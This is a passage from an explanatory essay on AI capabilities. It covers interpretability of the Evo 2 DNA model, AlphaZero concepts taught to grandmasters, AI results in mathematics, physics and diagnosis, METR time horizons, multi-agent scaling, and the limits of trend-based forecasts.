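Neither set of scores can show whether a model formed a new concept. In the galaxy test, volunteers' votes defined the right answers, so a model that had found a better way to classify galaxies would have lost points for using it.

Brixi and colleagues therefore worked with the interpretability company Goodfire to examine Evo 2's internal activity. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite this activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features matched the boundaries of genes. Others matched spirals and sheets in the proteins that the DNA codes for, although Evo 2 had never processed a protein structure. The gene-boundary features also matched gene boundaries in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data.

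Bacteria keep snippets of DNA from viruses that have attacked them, stored between repeated sequences known as CRISPR. Evo 2's most interesting feature was active on these snippets and on viral DNA elsewhere in bacterial genomes. It stayed active when the researchers replaced the snippets with scrambled letters, so it was probably responding to the snippets' position rather than to particular viruses. Biologists first noticed the repeats in 1987 but did not connect the snippets with viruses until 2005. Evo 2 seems to have learned something like this connection from raw DNA sequences alone.

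This is good evidence that a model can form a concept without human text. But people already had this concept, and the search was likely to find a known one because the researchers looked for features that were unusually active on stretches of DNA containing something biologists had already labelled. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes a similar large-scale comparison with standard biological concepts. A feature that matches no label might be a discovery or might be noise, and researchers can't tell which from this kind of search.

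There is also evidence that some of what Evo 2 learned is shallow. Its developers deliberately left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data. They then found no correlation between Evo 2's scores and how well mutated proteins from human viruses work. Those proteins obey the same chemistry as bacterial and human ones, on which Evo 2 does well, so a model that had learned a general concept of what keeps a protein working should have done at least a little better than chance. Evo 2 might have learned such a concept without its scores reflecting it, since they depend on how typical a sequence is of the training data. Still, the simplest explanation is that it learned a great many families of sequences and much less about the chemistry they share.

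A model can also be useful without anyone extracting a concept from it. Bacteria tend to keep genes with related functions close together. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* used this pattern by giving an earlier Evo model the DNA surrounding a gene and having it write new genes with related functions. This is an impressive skill, but people can have a working gene without understanding why it works.

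### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The most direct search for a concept people lacked was in chess. People can see a chessboard, but AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so its concepts did not come from human players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) still found many close matches between its internal activity and human chess concepts.

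Concepts less familiar to people may be found in the later layers of such networks. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess model that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in its later ones. The later layers might contain concepts unfamiliar to people, or they might just have dropped information that the model no longer needed to choose a move.

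Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract the unfamiliar ideas and teach them to people. They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line from the same position, and solved

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

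where z⁺(t) is the network's activity at step t of the preferred line and z⁻(t) its activity at step t of the worse one. The condition means that the concept is at least as strong throughout the better plan. Minimising the sum keeps the concept simple, because most of the entries in v end up as zero. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

Most of the directions found this way were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, for each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving it, trained that version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. Only 2.4% of the concepts passed this test. As a control, they trained the same version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned much less. Second, they kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's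 own games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's moves in the same puzzles, with no verbal explanation, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

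| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. In one puzzle, AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke a small weakness in front of the enemy king. It later gives up its queen, worth 9 points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, and benefits only in the long run. The grandmaster given this puzzle had moved the bishop straight to its natural square. He solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

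The study is very small. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. If the lessons had no effect and each change was equally likely to be up or down, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about 5% of the time. The new puzzles might also have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves, though they think players this experienced are less open to such prompting. A second group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero moves would have helped to settle this, but the researchers ran that control only on the network.

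It is also debatable whether people lacked these concepts. Schut and colleagues could not fully put them into words, and they describe the example above as a new combination of strategies that players already knew separately. That is closer to better judgment about when to use familiar ideas than to a new idea like gravity. Still, the world's best players lacked this judgment, and it is much of what Steinhardt meant by intuition.

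The AlphaZero result does not transfer easily to biology or astronomy, because AlphaZero could try any move and soon learn whether it won, whereas Evo 2 and AION-1 learned only from recorded data. The abstraction barrier may therefore be lower in domains where a model can run its own experiments quickly and cheaply.

### One model for all the sciences

Evo 2 and AION-1 were each trained on data from one field. In *Building an AI Polymath*, Ho (2026) argues for a single model trained on data from every natural science. Ho, an astrophysicist who helped to build AION-1, points out that the boundaries between disciplines do not exist in nature. A good theory of the sun should also help to explain distant stars and the hot gas in a fusion reactor, so a system trained on data about all three might model each one better.

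Scientific instruments produce data in many formats, but Ho thinks these reduce to a few basic types, such as time series, images, three-dimensional snapshots and networks of connected points. Developers could build one tokeniser for each type and add tokens describing the instrument and how it was calibrated. AION-1 already does a simple version of this by marking which telescope an image came from.

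Ho reports that small and medium-sized experiments on fluids support the idea. Models trained first on simulations of oceans or biological fluids did better at aerodynamics and astrophysics. This is real transfer between disciplines, but probably the easiest kind, because similar equations describe the flow of air, water and interstellar gas. Transfer from fluids to genes would be far more persuasive. AION-1's trouble with stars and galaxies also shows that neighbouring subjects don't always help each other. Ho accepts that nobody has a good measure of how much knowledge passes between fields. One proposed test is to train a model on one field and then another, and compare it with a model trained only on the second field with the same total compute.

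Ho's goal is more modest than superintelligence. The essay defines artificial general intelligence as intelligence at the level of a talented undergraduate who learns quickly, and Ho expects a polymath model to help scientists rather than replace them.

Joining such a model to a language model is a further problem. Ho says current techniques for merging models can't combine networks with such different designs, and regards the best approach as an open question. Evo 2 and AION-1 can't show whether unfamiliar data improve general reasoning, because neither learned from ordinary text. Researchers could test this by training two language models on the same text, adding DNA or spectra to the training of one, and giving both the same written problems in unrelated subjects. The experiments with images suggest the average score would hardly change, though a closely related skill might improve, as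 spatial reasoning did.

### A new sense or a tool?

A general model may not need a new sense if it can run a specialist model and use the output. Goodfire and the Mayo Clinic built a system like this for all 4.2 million mutations in ClinVar, about half of which have unknown effects. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes how small classifiers use Evo 2's internal activity to estimate which biological features a mutation would disrupt. A general language model then turns the list of predicted disruptions into a plain-English explanation.

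On 154 well-studied mutations, the explanations scored 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 when the language model had only the database's basic information. Another language model graded them, so the exact scores are somewhat uncertain. But the experiment suggests that a general model can give better answers with the help of data it was never trained on.

The usual reply is that a tool's output carries much less information than the representation behind it. For example, a label that puts a galaxy in one of ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, while even the smallest version of AION-1 summarises the galaxy's image in 768 numbers. A language model that receives only the label gets no other information about the galaxy.

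The loss matters most for new concepts. Goodfire acknowledges that its classifiers can detect only known biological mechanisms. If Evo 2 had a concept that biology has no name for, that concept would never reach the language model. A tool that reports in human terms therefore filters out the new concepts that were supposed to make unfamiliar data valuable.

However, the chess study suggests a way round this. The grandmasters saw only AlphaZero's moves, a very narrow output, and none of its internal activity, yet they still seem to have learned something new. This was possible because the researchers chose the examples carefully, though they needed access to the network to do so. A language model could similarly run Evo 2 on thousands of altered sequences and look for patterns in the scores.

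Using a specialist model as a tool also avoids some drawbacks of integration. The general model doesn't have to use any of its capacity on DNA or spectra, and developers can replace the specialist without retraining everything. Liang considers the choice between unified and modular systems unsettled, and notes that unified models can be harder to interpret and control. Unified models may also learn to rely on one kind of data during training and ignore the rest.

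One compromise is to feed the specialist's internal representation directly into the language model, as developers do when they attach a vision encoder. To compare this with the written reports, researchers could ask each version of the system to explain mutations that work through a mechanism biologists discovered only recently. If the version with direct access explained them better, the wider channel would be worth building.

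The choice also affects how far a model could get ahead of people. A biologist can run Evo 2 too, so a language model that uses it as a tool has an advantage over the biologist only if it uses the tool faster or more skilfully. People would find it much harder to match a model that had absorbed the same knowledge into its own reasoning. But under Genewein and colleagues' stricter test, the experts have only the technology of 2010, so even a model that called Evo 2 as a tool would have an advantage over them.

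## Observations of AI systems at work

Mathematics is the subject in which AI systems have come closest to outperforming a whole field of experts. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. Some of the new solutions came from AI systems alone and others from people with heavy AI assistance. The most famous was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced working with unreleased Claude models.

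### Did the proofs join distant fields?

Earlier signs of AI's breadth came from several different systems, so they were weak evidence about any single model. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results from one unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that they cover most broad areas of mathematics. OpenAI counts 63% of them as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collects mathematicians' first responses. Xiaolei Wu opened the group theory section and found almost all the field's major open problems, then found more under topology.

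No single mathematician works at that level in so many areas, but mathematicians as a group cover all of them. An AI system can outperform the group through breadth only if it produces proofs that combine techniques specialists would not have brought together.

Roman Sauer described something similar. Sauer wrote that mathematicians each have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. One of Sauer's is to replace a manifold, a space that looks flat from close up, with a layered object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over a long time. Sauer and Sabine Braun had used this trick in a geometry paper, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work in another. The trick and both papers then appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, Sauer wrote, "could not be farther apart".

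The model applied a specialist's technique in two places where the specialist had not. This is partly what the breadth argument predicts. But Sauer had already connected ergodic theory to geometry, which was probably the harder step. The case is good evidence that a model can apply a known technique to distant problems, but weaker evidence that it can find unnoticed links between fields.

A result on the Riemann zeta function from the same release suggests that combining methods from closely related fields can also be very powerful. The zeros that determine how regularly the primes are spaced lie in a vertical strip. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the strip's centre line. Until October, nobody had been able to exclude zeros from more than a narrowing sliver at the edges. In a 199-page proof, the model excluded them from an eighth of the strip on each side. The number theorist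 Frank Calegari wrote that no one had imagined proving such a result without also proving the full hypothesis. Leech and colleagues note that the paper's stated contribution is to make two existing comparison methods compatible, and nothing in that description suggests that the methods came from distant fields.

Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions falls somewhere in between. The problem is whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they couldn't find a suitable way to define the whole numbers inside the fractions, which the model's proof doesn't require. The proof relies on new results about elliptic curves, which come from a different part of mathematics than the theory of algorithms, but mathematicians had been using elliptic curves on related versions of the problem for years.

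These are three cases out of 372, and Sauer's became known because it was surprising. A fairer test would score every paper by how far apart the subjects of its references are, then do the same for human papers that solved problems of similar standing. djbinder made a similar comparison to test some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

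Counting references would still miss any genuinely new ideas. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes of "clever new ideas" in the papers and expects mathematicians to do all sorts of new things with these ideas once they understand them. It may take months to find out how many of the ideas combine old ones. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to the collected reactions, pointed out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are. The release doesn't test that skill, because its problems were already open in the literature.

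### Physics and diagnosis

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. The problems were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers were marked wrong until the researchers found errors in the human solutions.

A world expert could solve a typical problem in the set in about a day or less, so the result is mainly evidence of speed and low cost. It is also evidence of breadth if no one expert could have solved all 50 as quickly. But for each calculation, a physicist had already turned a research question into one with a single right answer, which can be the larger part of the work.

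Medicine offers a more direct comparison between an AI system's broad knowledge and people's knowledge. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in which the company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The physicians could use reference materials. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

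The system's lead is 47 points on the very hard cases and 33 on the typical ones. That fits the breadth argument, because solving a hard published case often requires recognizing a rare disease that a generalist has never seen. An earlier experiment with MAI-DxO also suggests that access to knowledge matters. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, physicians without reference materials diagnosed only 20% of the journal's cases. The physicians and conditions differed between the two studies, so the reference materials may not explain all of the rise to 36%.

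Generalists are a weak comparison for this purpose, because a hospital can call in specialists. If a panel of specialists who discussed each case scored close to 83%, the system would be cheaper and more convenient but would add little to what the hospital's staff already know. If the system still scored much higher than the panel, that would be evidence that combining all the specialties in one model has benefits that consultation lacks. Real patients would also be a harder test than simulated ones, because they forget symptoms and bring up things they weren't asked about.

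### Long tasks

For longer pieces of work, the usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the evaluation group METR calculates it. METR estimates how long a human expert takes over each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

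P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and β is 1, the model completes 80% of tasks that take a person just under seven hours, and 20% of those that take 108 hours.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling every few months. METR also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

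The exact length of a horizon is uncertain because it depends on how long people take to do the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for the differences between people and found that they could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours might be anything from about 12 to 62. Difficulty for a model also does not rise steadily with human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and 30. The tenfold increase from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

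An AI system can have a long time horizon without a long context. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of OpenAI's mathematical results took about three hours of ordinary computing, or very roughly 1 million to 20 million tokens. The upper figure would fill a 1-million-token window 20 times. Unless the unreleased model has a far larger window, it must sometimes have worked from notes or made separate attempts.

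METR's longest tasks have answers that a program or a marking scheme can check. Agents do much worse on the work that people give them, according to companies' own records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports.

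These rates imply a 50% horizon of between two and three hours for OpenAI's in-house research, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. The gap is wider if the agent has to be more reliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, compared horizons at 80% success and found that estimates based on METR's were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times as long as Google's. He concludes that benchmarks and the forecasts built on them greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

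Part of the gap comes from differences in what the two sets of figures count. Naam reconstructed the METR-based figures from another index of model ability instead of using METR's own measurements. OpenAI researchers may also step in to save time when the agent would eventually have succeeded, and their choice of what to delegate could push the rate either way. But these reasons don't easily explain a 33-fold difference, and the missing-information problem that Qiu described is a likely cause of much of the rest. A task inside a company may depend on information the agent lacks, such as why a colleague abandoned a similar experiment, whereas a benchmark task comes with everything needed to solve it.

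Success also depends heavily on the type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. The odds of success were therefore about 11 times as high for monitoring. In October, doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of success by about 0.63, so it would take more than five doublings to reduce the odds that much. This makes the difference about as large as that between one-hour and 39-hour tasks. Some of it may be due to length, if the serving tasks were longer, but a single horizon clearly leaves out large differences between types of task.

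### Judging research and controlling a robot

AI research is the skill that matters most for the indirect route to superintelligence, and part of it is choosing what to work on. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which was better in each pair. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

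With only 92 pairs, coin flips would score between 40% and 60% about 19 times in 20. The best model was therefore barely distinguishable from a guesser, and a score slightly below chance doesn't mean much. The lack of improvement is more informative, because newer models have been getting much better at almost everything that can be scored automatically. However, the test measures agreement with experts, who may misjudge which research will succeed. Researchers would have to carry out some of the proposals that the models preferred and the experts rejected to find out whether the models' judgment is worse or only different.

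METR's work supports the same conclusion. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In September, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. If AI research requires this kind of judgment, the weakest-skill objection applies to the indirect route too.

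Physical control is another persistent weakness, though general models have begun to make progress there. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had several of them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

Benjamin Spiegel argues that physical problems can't be reduced to manipulating symbols. A general model that writes commands for a body it doesn't have is doing something close to that, so his argument would have led one to expect a worse result. But we can't tell from the test where the skill came from, because OpenAI may have included robot data in the training. A simulator also leaves out much of what makes working with real objects difficult, such as worn joints and slippery floors. Failing 39 times in 100 would be unacceptable in a kitchen, and it still counts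 against today's models if superintelligence is defined to include practical skill.

### Do more copies make a team more intelligent?

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is widely attributed to a swarm of about 10,000 AI agents. Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mostly add speed, because they can solve many problems at once. In the experiments Naam surveys, they do much less to help a system solve harder problems, and the gains often shrink quickly or stop.

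A simple model of independent attempts shows why this might happen. If each attempt has a chance p of solving a problem, n attempts solve it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each copy of a model has a one in a hundred chance of solving a problem, a hundred copies have a 63% chance of solving it. If the chance is one in a million, reaching 63% takes a million copies. Suppose a collection has equally many problems at each level of difficulty: one in ten, one in a hundred, one in a thousand and so on. Each tenfold increase in copies then brings roughly the same number of additional problems within reach, so going from 100,000 copies to a million adds about as many as going from one to ten. If the model lacks an idea that a problem requires, its chance of solving it may be practically zero, and then no realistic number of copies will help.

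This assumes that the agents work alone. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argue in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that general intelligence might arise in societies of agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any one model. They compare this with the evolution of multicellular life and of human culture. Genewein and colleagues likewise treat large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from AGI to ASI.

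The most systematic evidence on cooperation comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim, Gu and colleagues. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked independently and the software combined their answers. In the other three, the agents reported to a coordinator, talked among themselves, or did both. They tested 180 combinations of team, model and task, and gave teams and single agents the same tools and total number of tokens.

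Teams with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where different agents can look into revenue, costs and market conditions separately. A coordinator made almost no difference at finding information on the web, while agents that talked among themselves improved the result by 9%. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%, on a planning task in the style of Minecraft. Each step in that task changes what is possible next, so agents that divide the work use their tokens to explain the situation to one another.

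Kim and colleagues also found that independent agents amplified errors about 17-fold compared with a single agent, while teams with a coordinator amplified them about fourfold. Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If that threshold holds for newer models, teams will become less useful on any given task as models improve, though there will always be harder tasks to give them.

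Because the total token budget was held equal, each agent in a team of four had only about a quarter of the tokens. The experiment therefore tested whether dividing a fixed amount of thinking among agents is worthwhile. It didn't test what happens when a company adds a thousand copies and pays for all of them, which is closer to Naam's question.

In medicine, MAI-DxO has one language model act as a panel of doctors, including one who proposes diagnoses, one who chooses tests and one who argues against the leading theory. In 2025 experiments by Nori and colleagues, this arrangement cut the cost of tests by 70% compared with the same model on its own, at about the same accuracy. A setting that allowed more spending raised accuracy to 85.5%.

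OpenAI's October release shows that a better model can sometimes replace a swarm. Almost all the 372 results came from a single agent with a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in 11 produced a result. The zeta function result was an exception, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than the usual three hours of computing. Large amounts of computation may therefore still matter for the hardest problems, even if most problems no longer need them.

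Naam's other evidence comes from records of how much work people get from their agents. OpenAI's use of tokens per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If the relationship was steady, each doubling of tokens brought roughly 7% more experiments. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the highest figure at $23,000.

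The comparison shows sharply diminishing returns in the number of experiments, but that number is a poor measure of intelligence. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, so a shortage of chips would limit the number however good the agents were. The agents may also have made each experiment better, or spent most of their tokens on other work, such as reading results and fixing code.

None of this tests the fastest way for copies to cooperate, which is to share changes to their weights and so learn directly from one another's experience. Kim and colleagues' agents exchanged text, much as people do. To test Naam's view properly, researchers could collect problems that have checkable answers but that one copy of a model fails in a hundred attempts. They could then give these problems to groups of 100, 10,000 and a million copies, with the copies sharing what they learn in some groups and working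 alone in others. If the sharing groups solved many problems that equally large groups of isolated copies never did, that would show that a crowd of AIs can do more than make independent attempts quickly.

### Which advantage caused the success?

Several changes to the models arrived together, so no one could say from the autumn's results how much each had contributed. That made it easy to credit whichever advantage one already believed in. The models had been trained on text from nearly every field and could use long contexts, but they had also gone through more reinforcement learning than their predecessors, spent longer reasoning before they answered, and in many cases came from larger training runs. ryan_greenblatt (2025) described the same mixture a year earlier in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reporting that developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning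 and done several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, and that progress on software tasks was somewhat faster than before.

Models have made enormous gains in mathematics, physics calculations and programming, while their scores on *TASTE* have not risen. This pattern fits reinforcement learning better than broad knowledge as the main cause of the gains. If broad knowledge were the main cause, models should have improved wherever they had read widely, including at judging research proposals, since they have read more papers than any expert. Reinforcement learning should produce gains mostly where a program can check the answer. As Newsroom America explains, developers find that kind of training harder to use when they can't say exactly what counts as success or have to wait a long time to see it, and the choice of a research direction has both problems.

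Breadth could still be important, because it and reinforcement learning may depend on each other. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes does already, and a model that had never read about ergodic theory would be very unlikely to try Sauer's trick. Progress is also easiest to measure on checkable tasks, so improvement on other tasks may be going unnoticed.

To separate the causes, a developer could train four versions of a model, with broad or narrow pretraining data of equal size and with or without heavy reinforcement learning. Suppose they solved the following shares of a set of new problems (the figures are invented):

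| | Little reinforcement learning | Heavy reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow data | 2% | 20% |
| Broad data | 5% | 45% |

Broad data would add 3 points in the first column and 25 in the second. The 22-point difference is the interaction, the part of the gain that neither change produces alone. With results like these, no single share of the success could be attributed to breadth. A more useful conclusion would be that breadth helps mainly in models that have learned to use it.

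Four large training runs would be very expensive, but varying how a finished model is used is much cheaper. Researchers could take 100 of the problems that OpenAI's model solved and, with internet access turned off, run the model on each one four more times: once with the original settings, once with a much smaller context window, once with a tight limit on reasoning, and once with several copies in place of one. At Leech and colleagues' rough estimate of $100 to $1,000 an attempt, those 400 runs would cost between $40,000 and $400,000. The runs with the original settings are essential because the model might have solved some of the problems by luck, and would fail some of them on a second attempt even if nothing changed.

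Such an experiment would measure the contributions of context, reasoning time and numbers, but a model's breadth of knowledge is stored in its weights and can't be switched off. To test breadth, researchers could train two smaller models on equal amounts of mathematics, leaving one distant field out of the second model's data. They could then give both models problems that people have solved by borrowing from that field, along with other problems. If the breadth argument is right, the second model should do much worse than the first on the problems solved by borrowing and about as well on the others.

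## Trend extrapolation and the record of forecasts

A forecaster can extend the trend that led to the autumn's results without knowing what caused them. The forecaster fits a line to past measurements, extends it to a future date, and translates the resulting number into something a model will be able to do. Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT 2030 look like* (2023) recommends this method over the usual habit of taking today's best system and adding improvements that "feel reasonable", a habit he thinks underestimates progress in a fast-moving field.

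### The growth of context windows

Context windows show how each step can fail. Rickard's *The Context Length Observation* lists the early sizes. GPT-1 had a window of 512 tokens in 2018, GPT-3 had 2,048 in 2020, and GPT-4 went from 8,192 to 128,000 during 2023. Anthropic's Claude 2 had 100,000 in July 2023. Gemini 1.5 Pro had 2 million in May 2024. Llama 4 Scout was advertised with 10 million in April 2025, but *The million token models* reports that its recall gets worse beyond 1 million.

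After that, the largest windows stopped growing and other companies caught up. In June 2026, Morph's *LLM Context Window Comparison (2026)* listed thirteen models with windows of at least 1 million tokens and none with more than 10 million. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came later, have 1 million.

In 2025 Epoch AI reported that the longest context windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023. In February 2026 Patel told Amodei that windows had grown from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between 2020 and 2023 and had since stayed in the "same-ish ballpark". Both claims were about much the same models. Epoch AI included a model if its window was among the ten longest at its release, and the first models in the series qualified almost automatically. Llama 2 was included with 4,000 tokens, a week after Claude 2 had come out with 100,000. Such low starting points make the fitted line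 steeper. Patel was using "ballpark" loosely, since 1 million tokens is about eight times 128,000.

The table shows how much the growth rate depends on the choice of end points. The last column extends each rate for four years from 1 million tokens in late 2026.

| First model | Last model | Growth per year | Window in late 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (512, 2018) | GPT-4 at launch (8,192, 2023) | 1.7-fold | 9 million |
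| GPT-3 (2,048, 2020) | GPT-4 Turbo (128,000, 2023) | 4-fold | 250 million |
| Claude 2 (100,000, July 2023) | Llama 4 Scout (10 million, April 2025) | 14-fold | 41 billion |
| Claude 2 (100,000, July 2023) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2 million, May 2024) | 31-fold | over 900 billion |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2 million, May 2024) | GPT-6 Astra (1 million, September 2026) | 0.74-fold | 300,000 |

Fitting a trend carefully to many models avoids the worst of this, but it can still fail at the second step. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate was 10-fold to 50-fold a year. Starting from 1 million tokens in June 2025, those rates give between 32 million and 350 million by December 2026. The interval covered uncertainty about the slope of the past trend, but not the chance that the trend would end.

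Cost probably helped end the 30-fold growth in context windows. Filling Claude Fable 5's window costs $10, according to Morph. At the same price per token, it would cost $1,600 to fill the 160-million-token window that continued growth would have produced. But cost can't be the whole explanation, because filling DeepSeek V4 Flash's window of 1 million tokens costs only 14 cents.

The third step is to work out what a longer context window would let a model do. Epoch AI suggested that very long windows might let models learn on the job, with 10 billion tokens holding eight months of recorded screen work. Starting from 1 million tokens, windows would reach that length in under three years if they grew 30-fold annually, but would take more than 13 years if they doubled annually. The model would also have to make good use of what was in the window. Epoch AI estimated that Gemini 2.5 Pro could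 handle about 877,000 tokens at 80% accuracy, averaged over two tests. On a harder version of one of those tests, with more decoy passages, the same model scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens.

The end of the trend toward longer context windows is also evidence about the scaling argument, because AI's leap in mathematics came while leading models' windows stayed at around 1 million tokens. Better use of those windows may have helped, but longer windows can't have been the main cause.

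### From lower error to new abilities

Scaling laws look like a firmer basis for forecasts, because they fit the data much better than any trend in context windows. A simple one is

L(C) = E + A/C^α

where L is the model's average error per token, C is the training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants fitted to past models.

L is an average over all tokens, so it may barely change when a model gains an ability that affects very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication. If a model learns to multiply, and its error on those tokens falls from 5 bits to zero, its average error falls by only 0.0005 bits, which nobody would notice on the curve.

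Many useful tasks also consist of steps that must all succeed. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* gives the example of booking a hotel. With 20 steps and a 90% chance of getting each one right, an agent succeeds 12% of the time. With a 99% chance, it succeeds 82% of the time. Steady progress on the steps therefore looks like a sudden new ability. To predict it, a forecaster would need to know the number of steps and the reliability of each, which a scaling law doesn't provide.

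Forecasters can extrapolate benchmark scores instead, but Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. A higher score suggests that a model is better, but not by how much. On this view, it is hard to establish either that progress is "exponential" or that it is "hitting a wall".

Errors in translating benchmark trends into capabilities can also make a forecast too cautious. In 2025 Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* extended benchmark trends and concluded that by 2030 AI would be able to help mathematicians formalise their proof sketches. By the autumn of 2026 AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

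### Exponential or S-shaped?

Growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at first. The usual S-shaped curve is

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the time at which y reaches half the ceiling. An exponential curve that starts out the same way is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − y/K). When y is at 1% of the ceiling, the two curves differ by 1%. At 10% they differ by 11%, and only at the halfway point is the exponential twice as high.

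Measurement error can hide such small differences. A time horizon may be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and on an S-shaped curve the gap doesn't reach that size until y is past 56% of its ceiling. This comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty, because an error that affects every model equally doesn't change the shape of the curve. Still, a forecaster who relies on the shape alone will probably detect a ceiling late.

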